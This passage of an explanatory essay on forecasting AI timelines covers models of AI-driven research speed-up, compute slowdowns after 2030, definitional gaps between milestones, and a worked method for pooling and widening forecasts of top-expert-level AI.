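Part of the two-year item corrects a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In Kwa's equation, with the middle value of the difficulty exponent, the same doubling eventually makes software only 2.9 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. When efficiency grows fivefold a year, that is a lead of about eight months.

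The rest of the two years comes from lower estimates of how much AI helps before it reaches the milestone. About half of the old overestimate came from a bug, and the other half from an optimistic interpolation between the present and the superhuman coder. METR's November assessment casts doubt on this correction. If AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast, the December model reduced AI's early contribution too much. Diminishing returns would still apply, however large that contribution is.

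In Kwa's model for METR, the date depends most on the difficulty exponent and on how quickly gains in effective compute turn into automation. Raising the exponent from its middle value of 0.65 to 0.9 moves the date from 2032 to 2034. Kwa's inputs range from a 4.5-fold to a 67-fold rise in efficiency as AI goes from doing 50% of research tasks to doing 73%. The date reaches 2036 only if that rise is more than 37-fold. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, automation would reach 99% at the start of 2029 at the low end of the range and in spring 2034 at the high end.

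The share of research output that depends on labour rather than chips has little effect on the date, because both inputs grow quickly. As automation rises from 37.5% to 99% of tasks over about six years, the human labour available for each remaining task grows 62.5-fold, or roughly doubles every year, without any new staff. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year at first and about twofold later. Because these rates are similar, shifting weight from one input to the other changes the growth of research output only slightly. The share would matter much more if the supply of chips stopped growing, because extra labour would then have to drive all further progress.

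### Computing power after 2030

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in computing power would delay AI. It assumes that time horizons depend on effective compute, and that the computing power available for experiments is the only limit on finding better algorithms. Under these assumptions, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth in computing power, so halving that growth rate also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

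They applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, which imply slower growth from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success seven years later than if the trend continued. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the remaining progress falls in the years of slower growth.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family have nearly the same algorithms but were trained with different amounts of computation. Horizons rose with computation at a similar rate in both families, with some flattening among the largest models. The researchers call this evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

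Horizons have since grown faster than the 2025 baseline. At the rate since 2023, the 50% horizon will reach a month in August 2027, before the projected slowdown begins, so most of that four-year delay would disappear. A slowdown would still delay longer horizons. If doublings took 8.6 months instead of 4.3 from the start of 2029, a ten-year horizon at 50% success would arrive in March 2031 instead of February 2030. The theory also assumes that extra AI labour doesn't help, which rules out a software intelligence explosion, so it can't be used to argue against one.

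Slower growth in chips is one reason forecasters who agree about the near future can disagree about the distant future. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave 10th percentiles for an AC that all fell between January and June 2027. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. Halstead expects more spending on chips than the model assumes, because the model's projections date from December 2025.

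### How much of the gap is definition

The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 is 23 years earlier than the panel's forecast of AGI in 2050. Comparing both with forecasts for other milestones gives a rough idea of how much of that gap is disagreement.

Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, so their medians for it are around the end of 2027 or in 2028. That milestone is nearly as broad as the panel's AGI milestone. For these forecasters, moving from a narrow milestone to a broad one adds about a year to the forecast.

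Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, about 12 years later. Erdil gave this forecast after METR's assessment came out, so the difference comes mostly from disagreement about how AI will progress. That disagreement is smaller if Erdil's "full automation" includes physical work.

According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Erdil crucially disagree about how well benchmarks represent progress towards AI that can do people's jobs. So they could agree on every future test score and still disagree about the date. Past scores don't favour either view, since in the survey of predictions for 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted test results about as well as people who expected it later.

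Another ten years separate Erdil's 2040 from the panel's 2050. Some of this gap comes from the panel's strict definition of AGI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's results let us estimate how much. Experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be as important as agriculture or the rise of humans. Interpolating between their AGI dates gives a 35% chance of AGI by about 2047, so the strict definition adds about seven years. This may be an overestimate, because the figure for AI's importance is an average and the AGI figures are medians.

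The remaining three years could come from the panel having to allow for wars and pauses, or from evidence that appeared after it answered in the spring.

On this rough count, about eight of the 23 years come from differences in definition, 12 from disagreement about the technology, and three from a mixture of conditions and newer evidence. The gap due to definition depends on how fast a forecaster expects progress to be after a SAR, so eight years is not a standard correction. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion might add only a year or two to a SAR date to get a date for the panel's AGI, while someone who expects slow progress might add more than a decade.

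### What would settle each assumption

The shape of the capability trend will be hard to determine within a year. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon will double 3.1 times in the next 12 months, compared with 2.8 times if each doubling takes a steady 4.3 months. The resulting horizons would differ by only about a quarter, far less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. After two years they would differ 4.5-fold, but some forecasters expect a SAR before then.

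Another year of scores on Anthropic's capabilities index may clarify AI's contribution to research sooner. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's assessment.

| Assumption | What to measure | Result favouring earlier dates | Result favouring later dates |
|---|---|---|---|
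| Shape of the trend | METR's doubling time over two years | Falls to about two months | Rises to about seven months |
| Benchmarks represent real work | Horizons on tasks inside AI companies | Gap with benchmarks shrinks | Gap keeps growing |
| AI is speeding up research | Anthropic's index over the next year | Rises by more than 29 points | Rises by about 15 points |
| Improvements get harder to find | Software progress as AI's uplift to researchers grows | Speeds up with uplift | Stays flat despite more uplift |
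| Capability turns into automation | Research tasks newly automated each year | Number keeps rising | Number falls while test scores rise |
| Computing power after 2030 | Orders for chips and data centres for 2029–30 | Growth stays near 2.6-fold a year | Growth falls well below twofold |
| A SAR soon leads to broader AI | Time from the first SAR to AI that can do most office jobs | Months | Many years |

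Kwa suggests giving older models the tasks people now use newer models for. This would show how much automation each gain in capability brings. Repeated trials of coding uplift would also help, but they are hard to run because developers are reluctant to work without AI.

Revenue growth already provides one piece of evidence about timelines. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would favour shorter timelines, and twofold or less would favour longer ones. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew about five and a half times in the year to the third quarter, though growth slowed in the autumn.

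Success at long, open-ended research would be stronger evidence than another coding record. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration would be if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects. The median answer rose to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. Both groups thought that beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would tell them little, because many of them already expected AI to do so by 2027.

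If 2027 ends without a SAR, that will only slightly strengthen the evidence for the panel's much later date. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.

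## How to combine the sources into one estimate

Combining the sources takes six steps. A forecaster chooses a milestone and a condition, converts each source into probabilities for the same dates, groups sources that share evidence, weights and averages the groups, widens the result to account for model error, and then allows for a deliberate slowdown. The example below applies these steps as of December 2026. Many of its inputs are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the arithmetic in a few minutes.

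### One milestone and one condition

The example estimates when Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive, meaning AI that equals or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The example initially assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. TED-AI is broader than the automation of AI research and narrower than the survey milestones that include physical work, so forecasts from most sources need only a modest correction.

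The example uses the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2028, 2030 and 2040 instead of a median date. Medians are awkward to average because some sources never reach 50%. For instance, Davidson's combined base rates give AGI only a 20% chance by 2100.

### Converting each source

In November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The example takes the midpoint, 50%, and extrapolates to 60% by the end of 2028, 75% by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If TED-AI arrives a year after that, his forecast becomes about 45% for TED-AI by the end of 2028, and the example guesses 75% by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The same one-year lag moves the median of Kwa's model from 2032 to 2033, which suggests roughly 2% by the end of 2028, 10% by 2030 and 85% by 2040.

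The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast AGI that is on sale at a limited price and recognised as AGI by most panellists. TED-AI needs more skill but doesn't have to meet those conditions, so the example assumes it comes three years earlier. The chance of TED-AI by 2040 is then the panel's chance of AGI by 2043, or 27%. If the panel's probability rises evenly until 2039, the same shift gives 8% by 2028 and 11% by 2030. The panel also had to allow for pauses. To remove that allowance, the example divides the three figures by the chance that no pause interferes, which it assumes is 80%, 85% and 90%.

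For AI researchers, the example uses the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forecast by Grace and colleagues, which gives a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047. HLMI includes physical work, so it should arrive later than TED-AI. But the researchers' much later answers about whole occupations suggest that the HLMI forecast is too early. The example assumes that these two corrections cancel out and uses the forecast unchanged.

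Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years and a median of 2040 for full automation. The example uses 15% by 2028 and 55% by 2040, with a straight line between them. The 2040 figure is 55% rather than 50% because full automation may include physical work.

| Source | Correction | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | None | 60% | 75% | 90% |
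| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | One year later | 45% | 75% | 90% |
| Kwa, February 2026 | One year later | 2% | 10% | 85% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Slightly earlier | 15% | 22% | 55% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Three years earlier, pauses removed | 10% | 13% | 30% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | None | 12% | 17% | 37% |

### Grouping sources that share evidence

The AI Futures Project, Mowshowitz and Kwa all rely on METR's measurements, so the example puts them in one group. If everyone counted equally, adding Patel and Cotra, who also cite METR's assessment of Anthropic, would raise the group's share from three sixths to five eighths without adding any new measurements.

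Davidson's base rates are missing from the table because they come in later, as a fallback in case the other sources are badly wrong.

### Two ways to average

If three sources put the chance of a milestone at 80%, 30% and 5%, the linear average is their sum divided by three, or about 38%.

To take the geometric mean of odds, the forecaster first converts each probability into odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds here are 4, 0.43 and 0.053. Their product is 0.09, and the cube root of that is 0.45, which corresponds to a probability of 31%. If the weights are unequal, the forecaster raises each source's odds to the power of its weight before multiplying.

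Extreme forecasts affect the geometric mean much more than the linear average. If the third source says 0.1% instead of 5%, the linear average falls only to 37%, but the geometric mean falls to 11%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the source has strong evidence for such a low figure, but a serious fault if the source is merely overconfident. A single forecast of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean zero. Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean on the AI Impacts survey because many of the curves fitted to the answers were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%.

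*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear average. Suppose one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which. The chance of an event is then the linear average of the models' probabilities, with each model weighted by the chance that it is the right one. The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. A forecaster can avoid this problem in timelines by averaging the chance that the event happens by each date, rather than the chance that it happens within each period.

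Commenters on the essay defended the geometric mean. One simulated experts who followed the same stream of information but each stopped at a random moment. Forecasts tended to become more extreme as information accumulated, so the extreme ones deserved more weight. The geometric mean of the odds gave better results across a wide range of settings. Another commenter imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The linear average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain.

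The geometric mean also did slightly better on real questions. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.116, against 0.122 for the linear average. Both averages gave recent forecasts more weight. Without that weighting, the errors were 0.130 and 0.138, so the weighting reduced the error more than the choice of formula did.

The linear average suits conflicting views of how the world works, such as that AI research will soon automate itself or that the need for experiments will hold it back for decades. The geometric mean suits several people's noisy readings of the same evidence. Neither is right for forecasters with fully independent evidence, though few timeline forecasters have that. For example, if two people start at 50% and each separately finds evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%, someone with both pieces of evidence should estimate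 10%.

### Epoch AI's two pooled medians

Epoch AI used both methods in a literature review in January 2023. Eight staff members weighted five models and five judgement-based forecasts by how much they trusted each one. Cotra's biological anchors got the most weight among the models that look at the details of AI progress, and Davidson's base rates got the most among those that don't. Samotsvety's forecast got the most weight among the judgement-based forecasts.

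The review took a linear average of the models' probabilities because each model starts from different assumptions. It averaged the forecasters' odds because each forecaster had already tried to take everything into account. The pooled median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the forecasters' judgements.

Averaging the two medians, which gives 2067, would count the models twice, because the judgements are already partly based on the models. Cotra appears on both lists, with a model and with a personal forecast based on it, and Karnofsky drew on several of the other models. Epoch AI treated the models as a starting point for forming a view, and the judgements as views that people had reached after considering such models and much else.

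Even averaging only the models is open to objection, because they can cover different ways of reaching the same result. One model gives a 25% chance that scientists could copy a human brain in a computer by 2050. Cotra's model, which is about training AI, gives 47% by the same year. Either approach could succeed, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one does by 2050 is 60% (1 − 0.75 × 0.53). In that case, any average of the two would be too low, because it must fall between 25% and 47%.

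The weights also depended heavily on who chose them. One staff member gave Cotra's model 14% of the total and another gave it 83%. Epoch AI warned that the combined result was sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method of averaging, partly because some of the models have medians centuries away. The dates are now outdated, but the separation of models from judgements is still worth copying.

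### Pooling the example

Within the METR group, the AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz drew somewhat different conclusions from the same assessment in the same month. Averaging their odds gives 53%, 75% and 90%.

Kwa's model needs different treatment because it dates from nine months before the assessment. It assumes that AI's help with research grows slowly, and METR's finding either shows that this is wrong or turns out to be a one-off gain. The example therefore uses a linear average, with two thirds of the weight on the November forecasts and one third on Kwa, which gives 36%, 53% and 88% for the group. Averaging odds with the same weights would have given only 23% for 2028, because Kwa's 2% would have pulled the result down much further.

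The METR group gets half the weight. It has the newest evidence and the only direct measurements of AI speeding up AI research, but the measurements come from one company and outsiders can't see most of them. Erdil gets 25% for a detailed argument revised after the assessment. The panel gets 20% because it answered before the assessment and has repeatedly underestimated benchmark progress. The 2023 survey gets 5%.

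These groups disagree about how the world works, so the example again uses the linear average, which gives 24%, 35% and 66%. The geometric mean would give 22%, 33% and 70%. The weights matter much more than the choice of average. If the METR group gets a quarter of the weight, the chance by 2030 falls to 27%, and if it gets three quarters, the chance rises to 44%.

### Widening for model error

Forecasters who build models rarely adopt the output unchanged. The AI Futures Project reported that Lifland adjusted the December 2025 model's forecast for the Automated Coder to allow for problems outside the model. This moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

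A similar adjustment had worked for Lifland before. The model behind *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland chose 2030. When the group later found errors in that model, most of the corrections moved the date later. The second adjustment has held up poorly. By August 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, earlier than the model output that Lifland had considered too early eight months before. Unknown errors can lie in either direction, so spreading out the probabilities is safer than adding a fixed delay to every model's estimate.

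Halstead did something closer to this in August. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. According to the AI Futures Project, Halstead found this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. This is equivalent to assuming that the model is wrong and no Automated Coder arrives by the given date, with a weight of one-seventh for 2030 and about one-ninth for 2035.

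The example gives an eighth of the weight to the possibility that all its sources are wrong, and uses Davidson's yearly formula for that case. The formula gives TED-AI a 0.5% chance by 2028, 1% by 2030 and 4% by 2040, so the pooled figures fall to 21%, 31% and 58%. It also gives an 83% chance of no TED-AI this century. An eighth of that is just over 10%, so the pooled 90th percentile is after 2100, even though the median is about 2037.

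The estimate needs no extra adjustment for the possibility that forecasts are too late, because the METR group already gives early arrival a substantial chance. Someone who left that group out would have to widen the estimate towards both earlier and later dates.

### Allowing for a deliberate slowdown

The last step is to estimate the chance that a slowdown would delay TED-AI past each date if it would otherwise have arrived in time. A one-year pause could easily delay it past 2028, but a slowdown would usually have to last much longer to delay it past 2040. The example uses 20% for 2028, 15% for 2030 and 10% for 2040.

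These should be higher than the forecaster's general expectation of a slowdown, because if TED-AI is technically possible by 2028, AI will already be alarming governments in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is a useful reference because it asked its panel when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. But the panel's probability of a restriction would be too high to use as the chance of a slowdown, since a government can restrict one release far more easily than it can slow a whole industry.

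| Stage of the estimate | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR group alone | 36% | 53% | 88% |
| All groups, weighted | 24% | 35% | 66% |
| Widened for model error | 21% | 31% | 58% |
| Allowing for a slowdown | 17% | 26% | 52% |

In the final estimate, TED-AI has about a one in six chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and its median arrival year is about 2039.

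### How far to defer to others

The weights in the example determine how much the forecaster defers to other people. The AI Futures Project advises against simply adopting the experts' view, because experts disagree widely and most don't seem to have thought much about forecasting AGI. That is a good reason to examine the arguments but a weaker one to trust one's own conclusion, since the people who have thought hardest about the question also disagree.

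Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, share a model and discuss the same evidence, yet a commenter on the August update pointed out that their forecasts had not drawn closer. In Lifland and colleagues' discussion with readers, one of the forecasters called this somewhat concerning. Another reader preferred a group with varied views and no pressure to conform. That preference is reasonable, because if colleagues converge merely out of politeness, outsiders lose the information in their disagreement.

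Deferring to a model raises the same problem as deferring to a person. In December 2025, Kokotajlo felt strongly that the Automated Coder was no more than five years away, but he moved his estimate later because the new model gave later dates. METR's assessment then implied a faster speed-up than even Kokotajlo's version of a later model had allowed for. This is a reason for forecasters to write down their intuitive estimate before looking at a model's output, though one case can't establish that intuition beats modelling.

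People inside AI companies may know things that outsiders don't, but they also have reasons to exaggerate. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project noted that some company researchers it respects expected automated AI research sooner than it did, and said so in private as well as in public. The project gave this a little weight. Saying the same thing in private is some evidence that the researchers believe it, though they could all be making the same mistake.

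Deference can also make forecasts seem more independent than they are. If ten forecasters each move halfway towards the others before publishing, a reader may mistake their similar dates for ten separate confirmations. Ryan Greenblatt tries to prevent this by publishing probabilities close to those he would hold without deferring to anyone. A newcomer can do the same by keeping two estimates, one based on their own reading of the arguments and one that also accounts for other people's views. Only the first is useful evidence to others, but the second is a better guide to decisions.

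### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that most people should have a distribution wide enough to include both short and long timelines. Informed people from many fields have disagreed about the question for years. If your range is narrow, you must believe that hardly any of them see the matter more clearly than you do, although among equals about half should.

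Ord adds that the best-known forecasters have broad distributions. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for TED-AI ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides that distribution by American presidential term, which gives a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Planning only for the most likely term would leave out almost two thirds of the probability.

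Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years. Wiblin's later interview gives the same median and reports that Ord can't rule out transformative AI within nine months. The worked estimate is close to Ord's for distant dates but gives more probability to the next few years. This similarity only weakly supports the worked estimate, because Ord also starts from the disagreement among forecasters.

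The breadth matters for plans that take years to work. Ord thinks a new book needs about five years to have an effect, and that there is a one in five chance transformative AI arrives sooner. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, and may still be the best use of the writer's time.

In reply, Greenblatt accepts that distributions should be broad but argues that most people should still concentrate on short timelines. The argument is that AI is more dangerous if it arrives early, that an early arrival is easier to plan for because less will have changed, and that work aimed at it usually remains useful if AI comes later. Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five, and did not think that deferring to other experts would change these estimates much.

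This reply is about where to spend effort, so it gives no reason to narrow the distribution. A person who puts 17% on 2028 can reasonably spend half their time preparing for it, as long as their forecast stays at 17%. A better objection to Ord's argument is that disagreement determines how wide an estimate should be but not where its middle belongs. Some of the disagreement among experts also comes from forecasts that predate the newest evidence. Giving old forecasts less weight, as the example does with the survey, addresses this.

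### Keeping a log

Forecasters sometimes forget their own estimates, and a short written entry prevents most of this confusion. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's spring update claimed to hold views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked the numbers and found them close to Lifland's on both milestones. The commenter admitted that these views aren't very stable.

| Item | Example entry |
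|---|---|
| Date | 5 December 2026 |
| Milestone | TED-AI |
| Own view before deferring | 30% by 2028, 45% by 2030, 75% by 2040 |
| Pooled view, no slowdown | 21%, 31%, 58% |
| Pooled view, slowdown allowed for | 17%, 26%, 52% |
| Weights | METR group 50%, Erdil 25%, panel 20%, survey 5%; then an eighth of the total to base rates |
| What would change it | Anthropic's capabilities index over the next year: a rise of 29 points or more takes the METR group to 75%, a rise of about 15 takes it to 25% |
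| Next review | March 2027, or after METR's next assessment |

The forecaster can also use the "what would change it" line to check the estimate. With three quarters of the weight on the METR group, the final chance by 2030 would be 33%, and with one quarter, it would be 20%. If the two results are equally likely, their average is 26.5%, which matches the current estimate. If the average had been 35%, the forecaster would be expecting to raise the estimate later and should raise it now.

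At each review, the forecaster should add a new entry with the reason for any change and leave earlier entries unchanged. If the milestone changes, the forecaster should start a new log, because the old and new probabilities describe different events.

Three signs of a poor estimate are easy to look for:

- It gives a single year, or a range so narrow that well-informed dissenters have almost no chance of being right. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists both dropping the error bars and dismissing dissenting experts among the common mistakes.
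- It averages dates for different events because their forecasters all used the word "AGI".
- Its author can't name a result that would move it later and another that would move it earlier.
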